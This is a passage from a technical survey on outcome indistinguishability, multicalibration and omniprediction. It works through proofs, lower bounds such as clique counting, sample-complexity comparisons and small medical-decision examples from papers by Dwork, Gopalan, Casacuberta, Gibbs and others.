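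A board may also look at many files at once. If replacing m real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time, changes the board's acceptance rate by more than ε in total, then some single replacement changes it by more than ε/m. Someone who can produce the other m − 1 files could use that step to detect a simulated outcome in a single file. Oracle-access OI with tolerance ε/m for single files therefore gives tolerance ε for m files, as long as the single-file distinguishers may draw real samples in advance.

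### The match with multiaccuracy and multicalibration

No-access OI is nearly the same requirement as multiaccuracy. Each group S corresponds to a distinguisher that accepts when x is in S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the fraction of the population in S times the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome in S. If every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, OI with tolerance αγ limits each gap to α.

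In the other direction, each distinguisher A defines two groups, the cases in which it accepts outcome 1 and the cases in which it accepts outcome 0. The advantage of A is at most the sum of the gaps in the two groups, so multiaccuracy with error ε/2 gives OI with tolerance ε. Deciding whether a case is in a given group takes one run of A, so simple distinguishers correspond to simple groups.

A distinguisher with no access to the predictor can miss a very bad one. Suppose every true probability is 1/2 and the predictor assigns 0 or 1 to each patient as if by coin toss. In any large group from a limited class, the average prediction will be close to 1/2, so the predictor is multiaccurate. A distinguisher with sample access sees each patient's prediction and can accept when the outcome equals it. It then accepts half of the real outcomes and all of the simulated ones.

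Sample-access OI corresponds in the same way to multicalibration, with the cells of a group in place of the group. The distinguisher for a cell accepts when x is in S, the prediction is v and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is again the cell's share of the population times the cell's calibration gap. Multicalibration exempts very small cells, so with m predicted values Dwork and colleagues need a gap of at most α only in cells that hold at least a share αγ/m of the population. OI with tolerance α²γ/m guarantees this. With α = γ = 0.1 and ten predicted values, the tolerance is 0.0001. To go from multicalibration to OI, they define a group for each distinguisher, outcome and predicted value. Multicalibration with error ε/4 on these groups implies OI.

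### A rule that looks random

In a variant of the two-bit example, each patient's file and a secret key determine the outcome. Besides the two symptoms, the file contains 256 random bits, and a function h uses the key to turn the whole file into a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if this number is below 0.2 for patients with neither symptom, below 0.4 for those with exactly one, and below 1 for those with both. So p\* is 0 or 1 everywhere, and a predictor that outputs p\* has a squared loss of 0.

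Let h be a pseudorandom function, which means that no efficient program without the key can tell its values from independent random numbers. Many candidates exist, though their security rests on unproven assumptions. If the values of h were truly random, outcomes would follow the old table of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 exactly, and no distinguisher could have any advantage against it. An efficient distinguisher with a noticeable advantage under the real h would therefore tell h from random numbers. So the table, with its loss of 0.16, passes every efficient distinguisher that does not contain the key.

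The restriction matters because a distinguisher with the key built in can accept exactly when the outcome agrees with the rule. It accepts every real outcome but only 68% of the simulated ones. Its advantage of 0.32 equals the average distance between the table and p\*, which is the most any distinguisher can achieve. If the class contains all circuits up to some size, the rule must be too complex for circuits of that size to compute, because otherwise one of them would be this distinguisher.

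The table also passes with oracle or code access, since the distinguisher learns nothing about the key from querying or reading four numbers. So even the strictest level of OI does not guarantee predictions near p\*. Dwork and colleagues accept this and describe their constructions as a way to learn an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot expose. Even if Nature follows a hidden rule, a bounded observer cannot use it.

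Predictions can also be limited by what a person's record contains. A genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine whether a person will repay a loan. If richer records become available, Dwork and colleagues propose adding distinguishers that read the new entries and continuing to update the current predictor. The limit on the number of updates still applies, no matter how often records are expanded.

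### Why not compare the probabilities themselves

A stricter standard, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability, gives the distinguisher a case, its real outcome, and either the true probability p\*(x) or the prediction f(x). The distinguisher must not be able to tell which it received.

One simple distinguisher makes this almost as demanding as knowing p\*. Given outcome y and number v, it rejects with probability |y − v|. In the hidden-rule example, it always accepts p\*(x), which equals the outcome, but it accepts the table's numbers only 68% of the time. Dwork and colleagues prove that if p\* is within an average distance τ of a function with only the values 0 and 1, any predictor that passes this distinguisher with tolerance ε lies within 4τ + ε of p\*. A predictor that passed it for the hidden rule would therefore have to break the cryptography. The distinguisher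 is useless when p\* is 1/2 everywhere, because it then accepts half the time whatever the prediction. It also can't be run on real data, because p\* is never available there.

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) and prediction indistinguishability nearly coincide for a distinguisher that accepts with about the same probability q whenever the outcomes are drawn from the probabilities it sees, whatever those probabilities are. A calibration check on a large sample is one example, with q close to 1. OI compares how often the distinguisher accepts f with real outcomes and f with simulated ones, while prediction indistinguishability compares f with real outcomes and p\* with real outcomes. In the second case of each comparison, the outcomes come from the probabilities shown, so the distinguisher accepts with probability about q. If both of these acceptance probabilities are within ε of q, satisfying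 either standard with tolerance ε implies the other with tolerance 3ε.

### How large a predictor must be

The update algorithm of the previous section also constructs OI predictors, using the distinguishers' tests as corrections. The same limit of 1/(4ε²) updates applies at every level of access, but the levels differ in how much each update adds to the predictor's size, measured in circuit gates.

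With sample access, each correction needs two copies of the distinguisher, one for each possible outcome. Both use the current prediction for x, which the circuit has already computed. If the distinguishers have size s, each update adds about 2s gates plus a little arithmetic, and the final size is of order s/ε². With s = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, there are fewer than 2,500 updates of about 2 million gates each, so the predictor needs roughly 5 billion gates. The same bound holds for no access, and it does not depend on the complexity of p\*.

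With oracle access, a distinguisher can query the predictor on up to q other cases, whose predictions the circuit has not computed. Dwork and colleagues replace each query with a full copy of the current predictor. Each correction contains the distinguisher twice, so it adds up to 2q copies to the existing predictor and multiplies the size by about 2q + 1. The final size is at most s·q^(O(1/ε²)). With ten queries and a tolerance of 0.1, up to about 25 updates could each multiply the size by 21, for a total factor of about 10³³.

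With code access, it makes sense to let the distinguisher grow with the program it reads. If the distinguisher's size may be a fixed power of the program's length, each update raises the predictor's size to a fixed power. If that power were 2, then 25 updates would raise the original size to the power 2²⁵, about 34 million. In general, the bound on the predictor's size is doubly exponential in 1/ε². This growth comes mainly from letting the distinguishers use all of the code. When their size grows only with the square root of the code's length, the bound falls to order s/ε⁴.

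| Level | What the distinguisher receives | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| No access | case and outcome | order s/ε² |
| Sample access | also the prediction for that case | order s/ε² |
| Oracle access | also predictions for up to q chosen cases | s·q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code access | also the predictor's program, with running time polynomial in its length | s^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

The number of examples needed depends much less on the level of access. Dwork and colleagues estimate all the advantages on fresh data at each update, which takes log(N)/ε⁴ examples for N distinguishers, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For arbitrary p\* and no access, Hu and colleagues replace log(N) with a measure of how finely the distinguishers can separate cases, which also covers infinite classes.

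If the learner already knows something about p\*, the class of distinguishers does not by itself determine how many examples are needed. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the learner knows that p\* is zero on one half of the population and knows nothing about the other half. Distinguishers that examine only the known half require no data, while those that examine only the unknown half, with no limit on their complexity, require the learner to estimate p\* there. The two classes are mirror images, so no measure of the distinguishers' complexity alone could account for this difference.

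### Simple distinguishers that force a large predictor

Dwork and colleagues use the problem of counting cliques to show that some of the exponential growth under oracle access is probably unavoidable. A k-clique is a set of k points in a network that are all connected to one another. Known methods for counting the k-cliques among n points take time that grows like n to a power proportional to k, and an algorithm with a much smaller exponent would refute a widely used conjecture in complexity theory.

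Counting larger cliques reduces to counting smaller ones. The number of triangles is the number of connections among each point's neighbours, summed over all points and divided by 3, because the sum counts each triangle once from each corner. In a network of four points that are all connected to each other, each point's neighbours have three connections among them, so the sum is 12 and there are 4 triangles. In general, the number of j-cliques is the number of (j − 1)-cliques among each point's neighbours, summed over all points and divided by j.

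Dwork and colleagues use this fact to construct a population of networks. They divide it into equal parts. In each part, the outcome depends on the number of cliques of one size, and that size increases by one from part to part. Since an outcome must be 0 or 1, they reduce each count to a single bit that is about as hard to compute as the count. Each part has its own distinguisher, which ignores cases from other parts.

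The distinguisher for the smallest cliques computes the correct bit itself and accepts if the outcome agrees. It accepts every real outcome in its part, so a predictor that passes must also predict nearly all of these bits correctly. The distinguisher for the next part queries the predictor about the smaller cliques among each point's neighbours, which the predictor must already get right, and combines the answers instead of counting the larger cliques directly. It also accepts every real outcome, so the predictor must be right on most of this part too. Repeating the argument for each part shows that the predictor must also get the largest cliques right.

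A predictor may pass while making mistakes on a few networks. A distinguisher that makes n queries could query many of those networks, and the errors could multiply from part to part. Dwork and colleagues use a method by Goldreich and Rothblum that finds the count for any network from the counts for a few randomly chosen networks. By repeating this and taking the majority answer, the distinguisher gets correct counts with high probability from a predictor that is right only on average. A predictor that is right on 94% of the networks in one part must then be right on at least 94% in the next.

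At the end, the predictor computes the count for the largest cliques on most inputs, and the same method turns it into an algorithm that is correct on all inputs. If the conjecture about clique counting holds, the predictor must be about as slow as the best counting algorithm. Each distinguisher still takes only about n³ steps, because it gets the hard part of the calculation from the predictor. With cliques of up to 30 points, a tolerance of 1/3,000 and n = 1,000, each distinguisher would take about a billion steps and the predictor at least roughly 10⁶⁰, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

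The lower bound has an exponent of order 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the construction. It rules out any general bound that is a fixed polynomial in both distinguisher size and 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues also derive a weaker result from a milder assumption, that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no efficient randomised algorithm. In that result, the tolerance shrinks as the inputs grow, and the outcomes are not efficiently computable.

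The hidden-rule and clique examples differ in whether the answers for some cases can be used to check the answers for others. In the hidden-rule example, one patient's outcome doesn't help determine another's without the key, so a small table is enough. In the clique population, correct answers about small cliques reveal wrong answers about larger ones.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used by courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm and not only see its past predictions. The lower bound supports this only in principle, because it concerns a specially designed population and gives no estimate of how much queries would reveal about an actual risk score. Their result on morning questions implies that queries are most valuable if auditors can still make them after seeing the case.

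### The ancestry in pseudorandomness

OI borrows the idea of computational indistinguishability from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string of the same length. The generator is a simple, mostly deterministic process that imitates randomness, whereas OI can use simple random draws to imitate a complicated deterministic world.

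Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a general result of this kind in 2009. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) states it for circuits. For every function g from n-bit strings to probabilities and every size s, there is a simulator of size of order s/ε² whose random outcomes no distinguisher of size s can tell from those of g with an advantage above ε. The paper identifies these simulators with the predictors that satisfy no-access OI, or multiaccuracy. The 2009 result generalises Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which is roughly that any large, dense network can be divided into a few parts between which the connections look randomly placed.

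The 2009 simulator is larger than the distinguishers it fools, and several lower bounds suggested that it had to be. Dwork and Tankala show that every 0-or-1 function also has a "supersimulator", which fools distinguishers much larger than itself. For a tolerance of 1/10, there is always a size s such that some simulator of size at most s fools every distinguisher of size up to s¹⁰⁰. The size s may depend on the function but never exceeds a fixed polynomial in n.

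The update algorithm makes this possible. In each round, it allows every distinguisher of size up to the 100th power of the predictor's current size. If one succeeds, the algorithm adds it to the predictor, which makes the predictor larger and raises the size limit for distinguishers. Each success lowers the loss by more than 1/100, so after fewer than 25 successes the algorithm reaches a predictor that no allowed distinguisher can refute. The earlier lower bounds fixed the simulator's size first and then chose a function slightly too complex for it, but a larger simulator can handle that function. The drawback is the size of the polynomial, which Dwork and Tankala bound by n to the power 10³⁰⁰. They point out that the construction for code-access OI already implied the result, although nobody had noted this.

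Supersimulators are consistent with the hidden-rule example. The four-entry table is enough only against distinguishers that lack the key. If an efficient circuit with the key built in can compute the rule, a simulator that must fool all circuits much larger than itself cannot remain a four-entry table, and it may have to contain the key.

Dwork and Tankala later included these results in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which uses supersimulators to study how much a small sample can reveal about an unknown 0-or-1 function. Suppose a tester with m examples and a circuit of size s can decide whether the function has some property or is far from having it. They prove that the property is then close to one that depends only on the function's average values over the parts of a fixed partition of the inputs, and that a circuit of size 2^(O(m))·s can tell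 which part an input belongs to. An earlier theorem gave such a partition, but sorting inputs into its parts could take exponential time.

### More than two outcomes

The definition extends to outcomes with several possible values, such as recovery, relapse or death. The predictor gives each value i a probability fᵢ(x), and the simulated outcome follows these probabilities. If A(x, i) indicates whether a distinguisher accepts value i, its advantage is the absolute value of the average of Σᵢ A(x, i)(pᵢ\*(x) − fᵢ(x)). With two values, this reduces to the earlier formula. Hu and colleagues note that predictors for more general outcomes can output a description of a whole distribution.

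Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, use indistinguishability with several outcomes to measure how hard the outcomes are to predict. They ask how much noise must be added before the outcomes look uniformly random to a class of distinguishers. In the hidden-rule example, 20% of patients with neither symptom have outcome 1. Changing each of their 0s to 1 with probability 0.375 raises the share to 50% and alters 30% of these outcomes. Bringing the share to 50% in the other groups alters 10% of the outcomes for patients with one symptom and 50% for patients with both, so the average over all patients is 25%.

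Nobody without the key can guess the altered outcomes with an error noticeably below 50%. Since the noise changed only 25% of them, nobody can guess the original outcomes with an error noticeably below 25%. Predicting 1 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else has an error of 25%, so the bound is exact here. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala prove a corresponding equality for any finite number of values and a wide range of convex losses, when the measure of noise matches the loss. They also use multicalibration to construct one way of adding noise that is nearly optimal for many of these losses.

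## How passing every test compares with the lowest loss in a class

Most machine learning aims at a low loss, and its usual formal guarantee is agnostic learning. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives the standard form. A loss ℓ(y, t) depends on the outcome y and an action t, which may be a prediction, a yes-or-no decision or any other number. A benchmark class contains rules h, each of which assigns an action to every input. Whatever process produces the data, the learner must return a rule whose expected loss is at most

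(the lowest value of E[ℓ(y, h(x))] for any h in the class) + ε.

The best-in-class standard, which compares a learner's loss with the lowest loss in a class, can be extended from predictions to actions. The learner may return a rule outside the class, and the class need not contain the true probabilities. The loss is fixed before learning starts, whereas the definitions of multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability (OI) do not involve a loss.

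### From low loss to the tests

A predictor with the lowest loss in its class can still fail some of the tests. In the two-bit example, the linear fit, with predictions 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, has the lowest squared loss of any linear function but fails a calibration test by 0.1. Whenever a predictor fails a test by β, an update based on that test lowers its squared loss by at least β², so the best predictor in a class passes every test whose update stays inside the class. The fit passes the test for a because adding a multiple of a to a linear function gives another linear function, but it can fail a calibration test because adding a multiple of a calibration weight usually gives a function that is not linear.

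The failed test matters for decisions. Suppose a treatment costs 0.45 and gives a benefit of 1 to a patient who would otherwise fall ill. Treating a patient gains y − 0.45 and not treating gains 0, so treatment is worthwhile on average when the probability of illness is above 0.45. Someone who takes the linear fit's predictions as true probabilities treats every patient with at least one symptom. Patients with exactly one symptom fall ill 40% of the time, so treating them loses 0.05 each on average, while treating patients with both symptoms gains 0.55 each. The average gain over all patients is (−0.05 − 0.05 + 0.55)/4 = 0.1125. Someone who follows the four-cell table of true frequencies treats only patients with both symptoms, for an average gain of 0.55/4 = 0.1375.

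A cruder predictor also leads to better decisions than the linear fit. It ignores b and predicts 0.3 when a = 0 and 0.7 when a = 1. Its squared loss is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the linear fit. Someone who follows it treats the patients with a = 1 and gains (−0.05 + 0.55)/4 = 0.125. A predictor with lower squared loss can therefore be less useful to a particular user.

Relabelling the outputs of the linear fit repairs it in this example, but relabelling isn't always enough. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0.1 and 1, where the event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If it is best to act when this probability is greater than a threshold θ, the boundary for acting is (1 − θ)x₁ = θx₂. At a threshold of 0.5 the boundary is x₂ = x₁, and at 0.2 it is x₂ = 4x₁. Relabelling the output of one linear function can shift its boundary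 but can't change the slope, so no single linear function gives the best decisions at every threshold.

### One predictor for many losses

The loss is often unknown when someone trains a predictor. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a heart condition, where a wrong prediction has very different consequences for a doctor considering a daily aspirin than for one considering cardiac catheterisation. New treatments may later have harmful effects that nobody foresaw.

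They therefore propose a standard that covers a whole family of losses. For a loss ℓ, let k(v) be the action with the lowest expected loss when y = 1 has probability v. For the squared loss, k(v) is v itself. For the absolute loss it is 1 when v is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and for the treatment decision it is to treat when v is above 0.45. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a benchmark class if, for every loss in the family,

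E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ (the lowest value of E[ℓ(y, h(x))] for any h in the class) + ε.

The predictor is the same for every loss, but the best rule h may depend on the loss. Converting a prediction into an action requires the loss but no further data. The true probabilities satisfy the definition for every loss and every class, but they usually can't be obtained.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated for the benchmark class is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too steeply with the action. Their version of multicalibration uses the real-valued rules h in place of groups and requires that no rule correlate noticeably with the outcome among cases that receive the same prediction.

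For the cases that receive the same prediction v, the proof compares a rule h with an imaginary rule that can see the outcomes. When the event happens, the imaginary rule takes the average of h's actions over the cases where it happens. When the event does not happen, it takes the average over the cases where it does not. Averaging actions cannot raise a convex loss, so the imaginary rule does at least as well as h.

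Multicalibration then makes the two averages nearly equal. If h were noticeably higher when the event happens, it would correlate with the outcome among these cases, which multicalibration rules out. A single action, the average of h over the cases with prediction v, therefore does almost as well as the imaginary rule. Because the predictor is calibrated, the event happens with frequency v among these cases, so no single action has a lower expected loss than k(v).

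If the average covariance between each rule and the outcome is at most α, and the loss changes by at most B per unit of action, the excess loss is at most 2αB. For linear combinations of the rules with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most W, the bound becomes 2αBW. With B = 1 and W = 10, guaranteeing an excess loss of at most 0.01 requires α = 0.0005, so the tests must be ten times stricter than for competing with the rules themselves.

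### Real and simulated gains

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives a more direct argument using the simulated outcomes that define OI, which the proof above does not use. If outcomes were drawn from the predictor's probabilities, following the predictor would be optimal for every loss. So if replacing simulated outcomes with real ones barely changes the comparison between following the predictor and following h, following the predictor must do nearly as well as following h on real outcomes.

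Loss OI uses a distinguisher for each loss and each rule h. The distinguisher computes the loss of following h minus the loss of following the predictor, and the average of this difference must be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes. This condition follows from two simpler ones. Decision OI requires the average loss of following the predictor to be about the same on real and simulated outcomes, and hypothesis OI requires the same for each rule h.

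Decision OI and hypothesis OI can both be written as tests of the residual y − f(x). Let ∂ℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the change in the loss of action t when the outcome goes from 0 to 1. Because y is 0 or 1, the loss equals ℓ(0, t) + y·∂ℓ(t), so an action's expected loss on real outcomes minus its expected loss on simulated ones is E[∂ℓ(t)(y − f(x))]. For decision OI, t is k(f(x)), so the test is a calibration test whose weight depends only on the prediction. For hypothesis OI, t is h(x), which gives a multiaccuracy test with ∂ℓ(h(x)) in place of a group.

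The linear fit shows how the two conditions can fail. The table gives the average gain from the treatment decision under several policies, first with real outcomes and then with outcomes drawn from the linear fit.

| Policy | Gain on real outcomes | Gain on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the linear fit (treat anyone with a symptom) | 0.1125 | 0.1375 |
| Treat only patients with both symptoms | 0.1375 | 0.1125 |
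| Treat patients with a = 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

The simulated outcomes reverse the ranking of the first two policies. Decision OI fails by 0.025, and hypothesis OI fails by the same amount for the rule that treats only patients with both symptoms. The linear fit is accurate for the policy that treats patients with a = 1 because it is multiaccurate for that group. A planner who used it to compare policies would choose the first, and the simulated gains would not show the error.

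The losses in the family determine how many multiaccuracy tests hypothesis OI requires. For losses of the form g(t) − yt, which cover linear and logistic regression up to terms that do not affect the choice of action, ∂ℓ(t) is just −t. The tests are then the rules themselves, and calibrated multiaccuracy for the class gives loss OI. The treatment decision has this form too, with g(t) = 0.45t and t equal to 1 for treatment. For other losses, the tests use functions of h(x):

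| Losses in the family | Tests required in addition to calibration |
|---|---|
| g(t) − yt, for any convex g | h(x) |
| Any loss that changes at a limited rate with the action | whether h(x) lies in a given narrow interval |
| Any bounded loss | every bounded function of h(x) |

These differences disappear if the rules only output yes or no, because any function of a yes-or-no output is a linear combination of that output and a constant. Calibrated multiaccuracy for the class is then enough for every bounded loss. For rules with many possible values, the extra tests can be much harder to search than the original class. Multicalibration gives omniprediction for convex losses but does not always give loss OI for them, because it uses only h(x) itself as a weight, while loss OI may also require testing a nonlinear function of h(x).

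An algorithm can reach calibrated multiaccuracy by alternately repairing multiaccuracy and relabelling the outputs to restore calibration, as the three updates in the two-bit example did. Each step lowers the squared loss.

### Rules that change with the prediction

Omniprediction is weaker than multicalibration. In an earlier example, the true probabilities for patients with a = 0 were 0.2 when b = 0 and 0.8 when b = 1. For patients with a = 1, they were 0.4 and 0.6. The predictor gave 0.3 when b = 0 and 0.7 when b = 1. It was calibrated and multiaccurate but too extreme within the group a = 1.

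No rule that uses only one of the bits can do better than this predictor, whatever the loss. Illness is equally common for a = 0 and a = 1, so a alone doesn't help predict it, and the predictor already gives the right frequency for each value of b. The predictor is therefore an omnipredictor for these rules. If treatment costs 0.35, following the predictor means treating everyone with b = 1, which gains (0.45 + 0.25)/4 = 0.175. A competitor that may use a different one-bit rule for each predicted value can also treat the patients with a = 1 among those with a prediction of 0.3. They fall ill 40% of the time, so treating them raises the gain to 0.1875.

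Swap omniprediction requires a predictor to do nearly as well as a competitor of this kind, which may use a different rule and a different loss for each predicted value. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold proved in 2023 that swap omniprediction is equivalent to swap multicalibration, up to polynomial changes in the tolerance. Casacuberta and colleagues recount this result in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* as an equivalence with multicalibration.

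One direction follows from the proof that multicalibration gives omniprediction. That proof treats each predicted value separately, so it still works if the rule and the loss change from one value to the next. For the other direction, if a group is miscalibrated at some predicted value, then for some decision the right action for its members at that value differs from the one the prediction suggests. In the example, 0.35 lies between the prediction of 0.3 and the actual frequency of 0.4, so the prediction suggests the wrong action for a treatment at that cost.

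### An omnipredictor can be wrong on average

The 2023 equivalence left open whether ordinary omniprediction requires some weaker condition, such as calibration over the whole population. Casacuberta and colleagues proved in October 2026 that it does not. An omnipredictor's average prediction can even differ from the average outcome by 1/4.

In a two-bit version of their example, the outcome is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and all four combinations are equally likely. The benchmark class contains the rules h(x) = a and h(x) = b. The constant prediction 0.5 is multicalibrated for this class because neither bit alone correlates with the outcome, so it is an omnipredictor for convex losses. Changing the prediction to 1 when the bits differ, and leaving it at 0.5 when they are equal, makes it correct for half the population and no worse for the other half, so it is still an omnipredictor. But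 the average prediction is now 0.75, while the outcome has frequency 0.5.

The first of the general proof's three steps shows that a predictor is also an omnipredictor if, at every input, its prediction lies between an omnipredictor's prediction and the true probability. This is immediate for the squared loss, because the expected loss at an input is the squared distance from the true probability plus a term that does not depend on the prediction. Casacuberta and colleagues extend the result to every proper loss, using the fact that each one corresponds to a concave curve. The expected loss of predicting q when the true probability is p is the height at p of the line that touches the curve at q, and moving q towards p never raises that height. Other losses reduce to this case, since the loss of the action k(q) is a proper loss in q.

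If an omnipredictor is at an average distance of α from the true probabilities, then either its overestimates or its underestimates contribute at least α/2 of that distance. Correcting all the errors of the other kind gives a predictor that lies between the original and the truth, and is therefore also an omnipredictor. The corrected predictor's remaining errors all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, and its average prediction differs from the true average by at least α/2.

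An omnipredictor can be far from the true probabilities. Suppose the outcome is a fixed yes-or-no function of the input that correlates with no rule in the benchmark class. The constant prediction 0.5 is then multicalibrated and hence an omnipredictor, but its average distance from the true probabilities is 1/2. The corrected predictor is off by at least 1/4 on average. A counting argument shows that such functions exist for any class of rules with bounded descriptions, at least when the inputs are varied enough. If the corrected predictor must also be efficiently computable, the proof needs an unproven but plausible assumption about how hard some functions are for the class.

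The result shows that a predictor can achieve low loss for many decisions while badly misforecasting their results. This is a limit on what the definition of omniprediction guarantees, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary learning algorithms produce predictors this lopsided. Anyone who could compute such a predictor could report the true probabilities instead, so nobody would build one on purpose. In the two-bit version, suppose treatment costs 0.45. A doctor who follows the altered predictor treats everyone and gains 0.05 per patient, while either rule in the class treats half the patients and gains 0.025. The gain computed from the predictor's own probabilities is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, six times the doctor's actual gain.

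Loss OI rules this out. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it requires calibrated multiaccuracy. The main condition is that the loss has a neutral action, whose loss is the same whether y is 0 or 1, and that the benchmark class contains the rule that always takes this action. In the treatment example, treating nobody is neutral because it gains 0 whatever the outcome. When the predictor is compared with this rule, any difference in loss between real and simulated outcomes comes from the predictor's own decisions. Loss OI with tolerance α therefore implies decision OI with tolerance α. Adding the two tolerances gives hypothesis OI with tolerance 2α for every other rule.

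Loss OI requires calibration only for the weights that the losses generate. For the treatment decision, the weight is 1 when the prediction is above 0.45 and 0 otherwise. A predictor can pass this test and still be miscalibrated at individual values, provided the errors on predictions above 0.45 cancel out.

### The cost in examples

The choice of standard also affects how much data a learner needs. If the benchmark class is unrestricted, omniprediction is roughly as hard as estimating p\* itself. Gibbs and Tibshirani show in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that if a predictor is at an average distance d from p\*, some proper loss with values between 0 and 1 has an excess of at least d²/210, and none has an excess above 2d. When inputs have ten dimensions and p\* is known only to change at a limited rate, the error of any estimate shrinks no faster than n^(−1/12), where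 n is the number of examples. Reducing the distance to 0.1 would then take on the order of 10¹² examples, ignoring constants.

The problem is far easier when the benchmark class has limited complexity. If the class has VC dimension d, the best methods reach omniprediction for all bounded proper losses with about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Finding a rule with nearly the lowest zero-one loss already takes that many, so covering all these losses at once needs almost no extra data.

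Gibbs and Tibshirani connect treatment decisions to proper losses. For each θ between 0 and 1, they define a loss of θ for treating a patient who stays well and 1 − θ for leaving untreated a patient who falls ill. Under a mild continuity condition, every bounded proper loss is a weighted combination of these losses plus a term that does not depend on the prediction. A predictor that supports good treatment decisions at every θ is therefore good for all proper losses.

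Their algorithm first finds a good rule from the class at each cost on a grid, then merges the rules into one predictor. The rules can contradict each other. A patient worth treating at a cost of 0.7 must also be worth treating at 0.3, yet the rule for 0.7 may select a patient whom the rule for 0.3 does not. With two costs, the algorithm resolves the conflict by checking how often such patients fell ill in the data and setting the prediction on the same side of each cost as that frequency. This adds an error of only about 1/√n. The predictor is deterministic, unlike those from earlier methods with the same error rate.

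Calibrated multiaccuracy is harder to reach when calibration is measured by the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between predictions and outcome frequencies. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that the error in calibrated multiaccuracy can't shrink faster than n to the power −2/5, even when the only multiaccuracy test is the input itself, a single real number. A learner needs many cases at each predicted value to estimate the gap there, which favours a predictor with few values, but it needs finer distinctions to follow how the outcome varies with the input.

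| Goal, with tolerance ε | Examples needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Lowest zero-one loss in a class of VC dimension d | d/ε² |
| Omniprediction for all bounded proper losses | d/ε² |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, measured by ECE | at least d/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 |
| Multicalibration, measured by ECE, for a moderate number of groups | 1/ε³ |

With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first two goals need about 100,000 examples and multicalibration about a million. Some earlier methods that reached omniprediction through the tests needed far more examples than this. Noarov and Roth cite one deterministic method whose sample requirement grows like d/ε⁴ + 1/ε¹⁰. When Gibbs and Tibshirani compared methods on simulated data and sales forecasts, those that work through calibration and multiaccuracy also had higher errors.

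Gibbs and Tibshirani conclude that such methods cannot be optimal for omniprediction. Casacuberta and colleagues reply that this holds only if calibration is measured by the ECE. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, uses a weaker measure, proper calibration, which checks only the errors that matter for proper losses. Combined with multiaccuracy, it gives loss OI at the optimal rate. Casacuberta and colleagues add that loss OI for proper losses requires both proper calibration and multiaccuracy, so no weaker condition is enough.

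The two claims are compatible. A small ECE requires passing the same sign-pattern tests that increase the sample size for multicalibration by a factor of about 1/ε. Decisions at different treatment costs require only one test per threshold, and these roughly 1/ε tests increase the sample size by only a logarithmic factor. The extra examples for a small ECE are used to detect calibration errors that would not show up in any single proper loss, though an auditor concerned with fairness at each predicted value may still want to find them.

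Noarov and Roth extend the optimal rate to deterministic omnipredictors for more general families of losses, using tests for the thresholds and for the functions ∂ℓ(h(x)). Omniprediction also differs from calibration when cases arrive one at a time, because omniprediction error can shrink faster than any method can achieve for calibration error.

### Guarantees that do not carry over

A learner that minimizes one loss over one class can guarantee a lower loss than a predictor that only passes tests built from simpler functions. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give an example with three random bits, where the outcome is 1 when an even number of the bits are 1. No linear function of the bits correlates with the outcome, so the constant prediction 0.5 is multicalibrated for linear functions, but any decision based on it is wrong half the time. The rule that predicts 1 when at least two bits are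 1 is wrong only when all three bits are equal, which happens a quarter of the time. An agnostic learner for such threshold rules must come close to that 25% error rate.

Adding the threshold rules to the tests removes this failure. It also widens the family of losses covered, because without these tests the constant prediction 0.5 can have a higher loss than a linear function when the loss is not convex. Casacuberta and colleagues note that with threshold tests, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim's result covers all bounded convex, Lipschitz and proper losses. The auditor must then search a richer class, which can be a harder learning problem.

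A predictor that passes every test can also do much better than one that only matches the best member of a class. In another example from Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, the outcome has probability 1 when a = 0 and b = 1, probability 0 when both bits are 0, and probability 0.02 in the two cases with a = 1. The best linear function of the two bits has an absolute loss of 0.25. A linear function can't be near 1 at (0, 1) and near 0 everywhere else, because its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). A predictor that is multicalibrated for a and b, with a small enough tolerance, must distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 0), and someone who follows it makes an error only 1% of the time. A predictor guaranteed only to have a loss within ε of the best linear function could have an error of 25%.

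Multicalibration also gives guarantees for groups within the population, while a low average loss may hide a high loss in a small group. For example, if a predictor is multicalibrated for decision trees of depth 5, then in every group that a depth-2 tree can pick out, its loss can exceed that of the best depth-3 tree for that group by only a bounded amount. This bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weaker for small groups.

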